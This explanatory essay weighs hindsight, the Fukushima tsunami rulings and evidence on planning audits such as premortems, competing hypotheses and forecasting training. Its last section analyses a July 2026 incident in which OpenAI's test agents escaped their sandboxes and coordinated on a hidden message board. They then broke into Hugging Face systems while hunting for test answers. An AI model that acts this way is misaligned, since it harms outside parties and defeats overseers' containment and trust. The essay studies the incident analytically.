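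Synolakis and Kânoğlu, who study tsunamis, think that competent engineers would have acted anyway. They cite a 1975 paper by the seismologist Masataka Ando, who argued that large earthquakes along one boundary do not simply repeat each other, so the last big one may not show how big the next could be. Other researchers had cited the paper 369 times before 2011. Historians had also long known of a great tsunami near Sendai in 869. All this work predates the disaster, but Synolakis and Kânoğlu chose it afterwards, and they do not say how many other published warnings Japanese engineers would have had to take equally seriously.

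Other plants on the same coast provide a fairer comparison. The table is based on figures that Synolakis and Kânoğlu collected, and lists the plants from north to south.

| Plant | Height expected before 2011 | Tsunami in 2011 | Height of the ground | Diesel generators damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 14.8 m | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13 m | 10 to 13 m | 12 of 13 |
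| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | 9 m | 12 m | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5 m | 8 m | 1 of 3 |

The Onagawa plant belonged to another company, Tohoku Electric. In 1968 its planners took the tsunamis of 869 and 1611 into account and chose high ground, though they estimated a height of only about 3 metres and did not know how high the earlier tsunamis had reached at the site. In 2002 the company went further than it had to and calculated 13.6 metres, using the same Society of Civil Engineers method as TEPCO. A planner at Fukushima could have asked why two plants on the same coast expected such different waves. The difference was partly reasonable, since Onagawa is closer to where the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 began.

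Luck also played a part. The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by a metre, leaving it less than a metre above the tsunami. At Tokai Daini, workers had finished a wall around the seawater pumps on 9 March, two days before the tsunami. Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres from Daiichi, also belonged to TEPCO, which underestimated the tsunami there by about 4 metres. That plant stood on higher ground and kept one of its outside power lines, so it avoided a meltdown and did not become a well-known case. An inquiry into Daiichi alone would treat the company's estimate as the cause of the meltdown, though a similar mistake did not cause one at Daini.

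### What acting would have cost

Whether the 2008 estimate justified action depends on which action is considered. Synolakis and Kânoğlu estimate that raising the generators by 6 metres would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and would probably have saved them, but they give no breakdown of the cost. The tsunami also flooded seawater pumps on lower ground, and an American panel doubted that raising electrical equipment would have been enough. To counter the claim that TEPCO had too little time, Synolakis and Kânoğlu note that ferries brought generators to the Greek island of Thera within 24 hours during a power cut in 2013. However, a permanent installation at a nuclear plant takes much longer to approve and build.

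Even someone who doubted the 2002 assessment could have justified a cheap measure. If a quarter of the earthquakes it described would have flooded the plant, and the assessment had only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the chance of a flood within 30 years would have been about 0.5% (20% × 0.25 × 0.1). A court later put TEPCO's loss at about 13 trillion yen, or $90 billion, so the expected loss would have been about $450 million. A measure costing $1 million would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 450 chance of preventing the meltdown.

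By the same figures, shutting the plant for several years would not have been worthwhile if it cost more than $450 million, which it probably would have. We know the $90 billion figure only because the accident happened, but a planner would have needed only a rough idea that a meltdown could cost billions.

### Different questions about the same tsunami

Since 2011, a parliamentary inquiry, scientists and several courts have judged how avoidable the Fukushima accident was. Their conclusions differed partly because they were considering different questions.

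| Who judged | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary inquiry, 2012 | What went wrong at TEPCO and among its regulators? | Both put their own interests ahead of safety |
| Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015 | Did the plant's design follow good engineering practice? | No, and the accident was preventable |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Must the state compensate residents for not ordering defences? | No, by three judges to one |
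| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Must four former executives compensate TEPCO? | Yes, 13.321 trillion yen |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Were the executives criminally negligent? | Not proved |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Must the executives compensate TEPCO? | No |

The parliamentary inquiry had the widest brief. Its members interviewed 1,167 people and concluded that the same bureaucracy had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. This finding depends less on the tsunami than the others do, because the conflict of interest existed every year, with or without an accident. They also suggested that the earthquake might have damaged the reactors' equipment before the water arrived, but Synolakis and Kânoğlu could not confirm this in later reports.

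Synolakis and Kânoğlu say that good practice for a nuclear plant is to look thousands of years ahead and assume that the largest earthquake inferred for a region could happen anywhere along its coast, rather than to ask whether a tsunami is likely. Engineers then add a margin of safety, such as a factor of 1.5 for shaking. By this standard, an assessment that experts rated as uncertain was still a reason to build higher, because uncertainty calls for a bigger margin. Synolakis and Kânoğlu also found simpler errors unrelated to the 2002 dispute. For example, TEPCO's model of the harbour was too coarse, and its engineers assumed the water would rise evenly, as in a bath, although a wave can climb to more than twice its height against a wall.

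The criminal court's standard was much stricter. Prosecutors had declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel voted twice to do so, and court-appointed lawyers accused Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, of negligence that caused 44 deaths and 13 injuries. The lawyers did not claim that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall or similar defences in time, so shutting down the plant was the only remaining measure that would have prevented the harm. The judges reasoned that a company legally required to supply electricity could take such a drastic step only if it had strong grounds to expect the tsunami, and that the 2002 assessment did not make it a realistic enough possibility. This reasoning is close to the earlier calculation, in which a more expensive response needs a higher probability to justify it.

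The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on 5 March 2025. Katsumata had died the previous October. The law professor Maeda (前田, 2025) writes in his commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* that the result was to be expected from earlier case law. He had called the prosecution borderline in *東電原発事故刑事控訴審* (Maeda, 2023).

One of the judges, Koichi Kusano, agreed with the acquittals but thought the lawyers might have brought a better charge. In 2006 the regulator had told nuclear companies to reassess the safety of their plants and report the results. Kusano argued that this required TEPCO to report the 15.7-metre estimate promptly, but the company withheld it for more than two years and ten months. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until it met the government's requirements. If TEPCO had reported the estimate in April 2008 and the government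 had promptly ordered defences, all the reactors at risk would probably have been shut down well before March 2011.

Kusano admits that the government might not have given such an order. But his argument relies less on hindsight than the charge the court heard did, because TEPCO could have reported the figure without deciding whether it was right. As with Britain's missing plan for SARS, someone could have noticed the omission at the time with almost no effort.

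### How much the verdicts depend on the standard

The shareholders' case did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and its judges considered measures short of closing the plant. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that the four executives had put off dealing with a possible tsunami. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges wrote that the men "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety". They also reasoned that nuclear operators had to take extreme care because an accident could bring about the collapse of the country, a standard that required action even when the probability was small.

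The difference between criminal and civil law cannot explain everything, though, because the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award in the same civil case on appeal on 6 June 2025 (UNB, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*). Shareholders could still appeal to the Supreme Court. CNIC thinks the High Court judges were following the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling for the state, in which the majority took a very different view from the dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura.

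Residents' suits against the state show the same disagreement. A court in Maebashi decided in 2017 that the tsunami had been foreseeable, and the Sendai High Court held the state liable in 2020. But according to Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021), the Tokyo High Court overturned the Maebashi ruling against the state. Its judges thought the 2002 assessment conflicted with the civil engineers' work, and that the real tsunami was so unlike TEPCO's estimate that a sea wall or watertight doors would not have prevented the accident. The courts were answering much the same question about the same assessment, and all of them knew the tsunami had come, so hindsight alone cannot explain their disagreement.

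Some judgments do not depend on foresight. In the Tokyo High Court's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024), the judges rejected a claim against the state because they were not convinced that an order to TEPCO would have prevented the accident, even if officials could have foreseen the tsunami. The ruling therefore does not establish that the danger was unforeseeable. Likewise, the 2025 acquittal means that the evidence did not justify convicting individuals for keeping the plant open, which is compatible with the engineers' view that the design was poor.

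### Two assumptions at Fukushima

TEPCO overruled doubts about its belief that no large tsunami would start off the coast of Fukushima. Its method expressed that belief, its own subsidiary calculated what would happen if the belief was wrong, and executives then postponed any action. Muto's request to the civil engineers was a reasonable way to settle a scientific dispute. If he made a mistake, it was not taking inexpensive precautions in the meantime.

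A second assumption has attracted less attention in court. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that nobody had imagined the plant losing both its generators and its batteries almost at once. The assumption that this would not happen was never stated, so it fits the strict meaning of an unexamined assumption better than the belief about earthquakes does. Someone could have checked it without settling what the trench off Fukushima could do, by asking what would still work if water from any source entered the basements where most of the generators stood.

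Near misses in other countries had already given regulators reason to worry about flooding. In 1999 a flood struck a French nuclear plant, and *Why Fukushima was preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) says that European countries then greatly strengthened their plants' defences. In 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the pumps of a plant at Kalpakkam in India, which shut down safely. A planner could have read the Indian case as proof that plants cope well with tsunamis, but the French flood had led other operators to spend money on flood protection. A Japanese regulator could have discovered this without knowing that an earthquake was coming.

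## Do methods for examining assumptions improve judgement?

Scenario audits are meant to prompt questions like the one about flooded basements at Fukushima. Organisations use several kinds of audit, but researchers have tested only some of them, and the tests measured four different results:

- More doubts listed: planners name more ways in which the plan could fail.
- Better calibrated confidence: planners' probabilities match how often they are right, so events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.
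- Changed decisions: planners alter the plan or choose a different one.
- Better outcomes: the altered plans do better than the originals would have done.

An audit of assumptions can identify problems with a plan without leading to a change in it. In 2016, participants in Exercise Alice listed some of the right doubts about British pandemic planning, but the government did not change its strategy.

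### Imagining that the plan has already failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article. After a team has studied a plan, its leader tells everyone to suppose that the plan has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet out of politeness or because of office politics. They take turns reading out one reason each until all are recorded, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The method uses hindsight bias, because a team that imagines a failure has already happened may find reasons for it more easily.

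Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". His source was an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). According to *The premortem*, a chapter on Jason Collins's website, they found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment does not support the word "correctly". A planner who lists 13 reasons instead of 10 has three more things to check, which helps only if at least one of them matters.

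Other experiments have measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza using one of five methods. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students assess a university's response to a possible security breach. Confidence fell more among those who imagined the plan had failed than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task.

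Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and neither experiment compared the students' confidence with how a plan turned out. Suppose a team lowers its estimate of success from 80% to 60%. If the true chance is 40%, the team's expected Brier score, the squared error described earlier, improves from 0.40 to 0.28. If the true chance is 80%, the score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20.

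Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing whether the extra doubts are good. They randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave each team the same plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel that did not know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and the premortem teams found more risks that scored highly on both. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at naming the surprises that had occurred in it.

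The 101 people worked in teams, so the study produced only about 20 separate results. The researchers also chose a project that had surprises in it, which favours whichever method produces more unusual worries. To find the rate of false alarms, they would have needed a second project that had gone smoothly.

There is less evidence that premortems change what people do. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to take steps to improve their results. Thinking about luck helped Wasserman's readers judge the Gurkha war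 without hindsight bias, but it doesn't show planners what to change.

Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, found similar behaviour in ten teams of game developers. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their projects might fail, and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs. The study had no comparison group, so some of those few might have simplified their designs without the premortem.

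Klein's examples are more encouraging. In one, a previously silent team member spoke up during the premortem to say that some military planning software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. A premortem is an easy way to bring out doubts that people hold but have not voiced. However, Klein chose the example to recommend the method. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and also judged the method favourably. It chose to study the method because staff there already credited it with finding risks, so it was selecting on the outcome.

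The best sign that these methods improve outcomes comes from an experiment in which 52 Army cadets, working in teams, planned and carried out six timed field exercises. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach than teams that used a standard military method, without taking longer. However, these were short tasks with immediate results, while a national pandemic plan may not be tested for decades.

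### Listing what must be true

A key assumptions check asks directly for the beliefs behind a judgement. The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a handbook for intelligence analysts, sets out four steps:

1. Write down the current judgement.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgement to hold.
3. Ask of each premise why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
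4. Keep only the premises that the judgement needs, and note what information would undermine them.

The handbook's example is the 2002 sniper attacks in the Washington area. Many people assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. The police arrested two black men, one of them a former soldier, in a blue car. The example works well because readers know which assumptions failed. An investigator in October 2002 would have had a list of plausible assumptions, at least one of them true, and would still have needed to decide which to drop.

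Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation for the US Army, goes further towards ranking assumptions. Planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would need major changes if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning some plausible event could make them fail within the life of the plan. For each one, they choose signposts to warn them if it is failing, shaping actions to keep it true, and hedging actions in case it fails.

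Israel's planners could have used this method in 1973. The conception was a load-bearing assumption, a report that Sadat no longer wanted long-range bombers would have been an obvious signpost, and sending tanks to the Golan was a hedge. But planners who believed the conception might not have called it vulnerable. The method still depends on the judgement it is supposed to improve, although choosing the signposts in advance would have made Marwan's later report harder to explain away.

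Neither method appears to have been tested in a published controlled trial. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), reviewing such techniques for RAND, found that American intelligence agencies did not systematically evaluate them. In their small pilot study, reports that used the techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes than other reports did. This does not show that the reports were more accurate, and it may partly reflect analysts using the techniques more often on subjects where the outcome was already very uncertain.

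Congress had nevertheless passed a law in 2004 requiring intelligence agencies to use such techniques, after the attacks of September 2001 and the error about Iraqi weapons. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) write in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that agencies have adopted most of these techniques because they look sensible. Methods meant to prevent failures therefore rest partly on postmortems of earlier failures.

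### Weighing competing hypotheses

The most thoroughly tested technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to stop analysts from seeking support for a favourite explanation. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and judges the one with the least evidence against it to be the most likely.

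Mandel and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH favours the second, which has almost nothing to support it, because its negative ratings total −1 rather than −2. Heuer's rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a theory can be refuted but never proved, but Popper was discussing universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Few pieces of evidence could refute a claim that a particular country is building a nuclear weapon.

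The method also tells analysts to set aside evidence that is consistent with every hypothesis. In October 1973 the Egyptian build-up was consistent with both an exercise and an attack, so an analyst following the instructions might have discarded it. It would have been more useful to estimate how much likelier such a large deployment was before an attack than before an exercise, which a rating of consistency does not measure.

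Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had about 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, were trained in the method and used it, while the others worked however they liked and were trained after the experiment. All of them read about a detained man who belonged to one of four invented tribes, and estimated the probability that he belonged to each. A table gave them the size of each tribe and the proportion of its members with each of 12 characteristics, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language.

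The task had a correct answer, which is rare in intelligence work. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the probabilities are as follows.

| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability after the 12 clues |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The ACH group was better at judging how useful the clues were, but the control group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and more coherent, meaning they came closer to obeying rules such as adding up to 100%. With about 25 analysts in each group, the small difference might be due to chance, but the result makes a large benefit from ACH unlikely.

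Part of the explanation may be that the two groups worked in much the same way. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the notes that the same analysts made as they worked, and found that 80% of the control group had drawn a similar grid without being told to. Most of the ACH group ignored the rule about counting only negative evidence. The trial therefore provides little evidence about analysts who would otherwise have used no structure. In practice, analysts also rarely receive exact percentages.

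Later trials relaxed some of these conditions but found no benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, and ACH did not make their judgements more coherent. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, taught ACH to some of 191 law students and gave the rest general information about biases. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than could incriminate him, and they rated his guilt similarly. Only about a third of the students taught ACH used the grid.

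Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 techniques was more favourable, concluding that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject this verdict because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a proper control group and seldom measured accuracy. One of them, from 2008, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in non-analysts but not in analysts. Much of the disagreement is about which outcome matters, since a method can change how people search for evidence without making their conclusions more accurate.

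Mathematical adjustments to the analysts' probabilities helped more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability and then averaged them across people, which reduced the average error by 61%. The adjustment requires no training, and an agency can apply it to judgements that analysts have already made. However, it cannot add a possibility that nobody considered, and averaging does not help when everyone shares the same false assumption.

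### Telling several stories about the future

Scenario planning, which Shell made famous in the 1970s, addresses possibilities nobody has considered. Planners choose the most important uncertainties, combine them into a few contrasting stories about the future and ask how a plan would fare in each. British planners had two scenarios for infectious disease but never tested the influenza strategy this way.

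Experiments suggest that scenario planning widens people's expectations. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after constructing scenarios, which usually helps because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Meissner and Wulf (2013) had 252 students work on a business decision, and scenario planning made them less influenced by how the choice was worded. A classroom exercise has no real outcome, so it cannot show that the students chose better.

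People can also assign too much total probability to a set of possible futures. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through scenarios about Canada and Japan. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%, and the effect was strongest among the open-minded experts who were normally better forecasters. In an earlier experiment that Mandel and colleagues describe, students separately estimated terrorism by al-Qaeda and terrorism by others. The two estimates added up to 2.4 times the figure for terrorism as a whole.

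An organisation that divides a danger into many vivid scenarios may overrate the total danger. Planners can partly correct this by rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100%. If they give three mutually exclusive futures probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, dividing each by the total of 150% gives 40%, 33% and 27%. The ranking stays the same, so rescaling does not help if they found one scenario more convincing only because they had described it in more detail.

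### Training forecasters and scoring them

Forecasting tournaments test judgement in a way that few audits have. In the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about world events. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took an hour or less, asked everyone the same kinds of questions and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The training improved accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6% to 11%, and the benefit lasted for at least a year (Chang and colleagues, 2016).

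The course taught forecasters, among other things, to start from a base rate and to average several estimates. In the first year of the tournament, the researchers also tried training in scenarios, which was less effective than training in probability (Mellers and colleagues, 2014). This comparison is more direct than any between a premortem and a forecasting course.

Officials make similar mistakes to volunteers. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. They estimated the chance that statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored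 by answering 50% every time.

At the start, Friedman told a random subset of the officials that earlier participants had been overconfident and showed them a chart of the results. They spent an average of two minutes on this information. Their Brier score was 0.274, about 6% better than the others' 0.291. But 0.274 is still worse than answering 50% to everything, and the officials took the survey straight after reading the information, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

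Almost all of the gain came from greater caution, which helps only people who are overconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the analysts too cautious. Making their probabilities more extreme removed much of the bias. Friedman's officials were answering a survey quickly, whereas the Canadians had been writing considered assessments. An agency would have to score its own forecasts to know whether to make them more or less cautious.

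General caution does not help a planner decide which assumption to examine, because lowering his confidence in all of them equally does not change which is least certain. Friedman's officials were reasonably good at judging which statements were more likely to be true, but worse at judging how confident to be in them. It is unknown whether this skill at ranking extends to assumptions that a whole profession shares.

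In another experiment, he asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 questions of this kind, the two average answers added up to 110%, and they exceeded 100% for 244 of the questions. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false. An official might therefore put the chance that an assumption will hold at 75% and the chance that it will fail at 35%. An audit that asks only one of these questions will get an answer inflated by the question's wording.

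### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Some AI developers now write them too. The engineer must state and support each claim on which safety depends, so an unsupported assumption should be easy to see.

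In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave condemned that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". It listed a fire in the area where this one probably started, but rated it improbable. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, the same reasoning that reassured NASA about the shuttle's joints.

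Haddon-Cave knew about the fire when he judged the safety case, but the count of open hazards does not depend on hindsight, since anyone who received the document in 2004 could have made it. However, he was selecting on the outcome, and the same weaknesses may be common in the safety cases of aircraft that never caught fire.

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) looked for broader evidence in a year-long study for NASA. They surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Most of the support came from experience and expert opinion. Controlled comparisons are hard to arrange because nobody builds the same aircraft both with and without a safety case. Comparing accident rates before and after a rule change is a poor substitute, since regulators usually change many things at once after a disaster like Piper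 Alpha.

### Scoring whole countries

Preparedness scores are easier to compare with outcomes, because the same pandemic struck many countries. The Global Health Security Index of 2019 rated 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain second with 77.9. Both had many more Covid-19 deaths per person than several lower-scoring countries.

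In an early study, Haider and colleagues (2020) found no useful relation between a country's score on the index and its mortality or how quickly it detected the disease. Abbey and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about wealthy countries. The largest of these studies, published in *The Lancet* (2022), compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It also found that countries with more trust in government and in other people tended to have fewer infections.

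Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found the opposite, that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. They used excess deaths, the number above what would normally be expected, and adjusted for age. Countries with good health services are better at counting deaths, so official counts make them look worse. They also have older populations. Suppose a virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. If infections spread evenly, a country where 20% of people are over 65 would lose about 1.1% of those infected, and a country where 3% are over 65 would lose about 0.25%. The older country's death rate would be over four times as high even if both governments performed equally well.

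These corrections are reasonable, but analysts chose them after the early results were known, and some members of Ledesma's team worked for an organisation behind the index. The groups also disagree partly because the *Lancet* group looked at infections and at deaths among the infected separately, while Ledesma and colleagues looked at total deaths. A government can have the laboratories and plans that the index measured and still use them late. Britain's high score gave ministers no reason to doubt the influenza strategy, because nobody compiling the index had asked whether the plan was for the wrong disease.

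### How far each method has got

The table sorts the evidence by the four kinds of result. A blank means that there is little or no evidence from comparisons.

| Method | More doubts | Better calibrated confidence | Changed decisions | Better outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Yes, in several experiments | Confidence falls, but calibration is largely untested | Mostly not, in the few studies that looked | Fewer fouls in one experiment with cadets |
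| Key assumptions check and assumption-based planning | A broader range of outcomes in RAND's pilot of several techniques | | | |
| Competing hypotheses | No more than with general advice on biases | No gain in accuracy or coherence | | |
| Scenario planning | More futures considered | Wider ranges, but probabilities that add up to too much | Some, in classroom exercises | |
| Forecasting training | Not its aim | Yes, in randomised trials | | |
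| Safety cases | Hazards listed, though not always assessed | | Claimed by practitioners | Claimed, without controlled comparisons |
| Preparedness scores | Gaps listed | | | Disputed |

The strongest evidence is for forecasting training, which improves answers to questions people have already thought to ask. Premortems and scenarios produce more questions, but the evidence that these are the right questions is weaker. An organisation could use a premortem to collect doubts and trained forecasters to put probabilities on them, but the studies described here tested the two methods separately.

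Better outcomes are hard to demonstrate, partly because it is often unclear what should count as better. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a 60% chance of winning $10 with a 20% chance of winning $100. The second lottery is worth more on average ($20 against $6) but pays nothing four times out of five. An audit that steered an organisation towards the second lottery would lower its success rate while improving its decisions.

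The calculation is much harder for a war. Lyndon Johnson and his advisers generally understood that sending combat troops to Vietnam was unlikely to succeed, but they did it because they feared communism would spread across East Asia. To prove the decision wrong, somebody would have to estimate what the war would cost, how likely it was to succeed, whether other countries would have become communist after South Vietnam and how much that would have mattered. A premortem would probably have given Johnson a list of doubts he already had.

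## What would show that scenario audits improve AI safety decisions

AI companies can also collect doubts and then ignore them, so a test of scenario audits has to start from the decisions an audit might change. Four kinds of decision matter most for safety:

- Release: whether a model is safe enough to offer to the public.
- Test set-up: how to contain a model while staff measure what it can do.
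- Choice of threat: whether to prepare mainly for outsiders misusing a model, or for the model itself getting round its restrictions.
- Research spending: which safety problems get staff and computing power.

A test set-up failed publicly in July 2026, and the published records are detailed enough to ask whether an audit could have helped.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, using tools and taking many steps without human direction. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with controls to keep it off the internet. Agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they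 were looking for answers to the test.

The tests assumed that the isolation would hold, and that assumption failed. They also relied on other assumptions, and OpenAI's report includes signs, with dates, that several of these were wrong.

| Belief | Dated sign that it was false | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test could not reach the internet | Some had done so by 26 May, and an internal team noticed cases at about that time | They went on testing |
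| Agents in separate sandboxes worked alone | The same team saw an agent using an improvised message board | On 27 June responders linked an alert to the message board and advised that the test need not stop |
| Every task had a legitimate solution | On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent an impossible training task by mistake | They tried to repair faulty tasks but could not catch them all |
| Closing the known routes would restore the isolation | On 8 July, a day after tests resumed, agents found another route | They noticed suspicious activity on 19 July |

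The belief about solvable tasks may have mattered as much as the belief about isolation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((93 ÷ 7) × (700 ÷ 198)). Few postmortems include a comparison like this, which uses the 700 solved tasks to show how agents behaved when the suspected cause was absent.

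The incident gives Turner's position some of its best support. Before the harm, staff had noticed signs that concerned the assumption that failed. By 5 July responders knew that agents had taken control of a service the sandboxes depended on. Without knowing anything about Hugging Face, someone could then have asked what would stop the agents if that service had another flaw. Instead, staff closed the routes they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, much as NASA had fixed each problem with the shuttle's joints and flown again.

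It is less clear that the signs stood out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents them as signals the company missed, but judging the responders requires knowing how many other alerts they handled that month. The alert of 27 June should have stood out among five others, but probably didn't among 500. The incident response leaders also did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its importance, until later.

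Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, titled her personal account on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She works on AI risk for a living, so her surprise suggests that the attack was not obvious in general. But she presumably had not seen the alerts from May and June, so her surprise is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's staff could have worked out.

Other people doubted a different assumption. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that staff were not monitoring new models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so the models could come out on time. The emails predate the attack, but the journalists reported them afterwards, and a warning about something that never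 happened would have been much less likely to make the news.

Frenkel and colleagues also report that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes from test environments. Misplaced trust in isolation was therefore fairly common among AI companies, and OpenAI's culture alone cannot explain it.

### Who chose the dates

OpenAI asked METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They could still establish a good deal about the agents. For example, Greenblatt (2026), in the same report,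 counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that used the message board.

However, the period they examined began on the day testing resumed, so it excluded the weeks when staff might have identified the faulty assumption. As with the Agranat Commission, the terms of reference limited which causes the investigators could find. The public relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of what happened in May and June.

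In that account, OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but the company improved its ability to recognise such behaviour after studying this incident. A fairer test would be to run the same system on records from other weeks, including quiet ones, and count how often it raises an alarm.

### What developers now write down

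OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which predates the incident, describes how the company assesses severe risks from models it has released and, in some cases, from models it uses internally. The model behind most of the July activity was a research prototype OpenAI did not intend to release. An audit that began with released products could easily have missed it.

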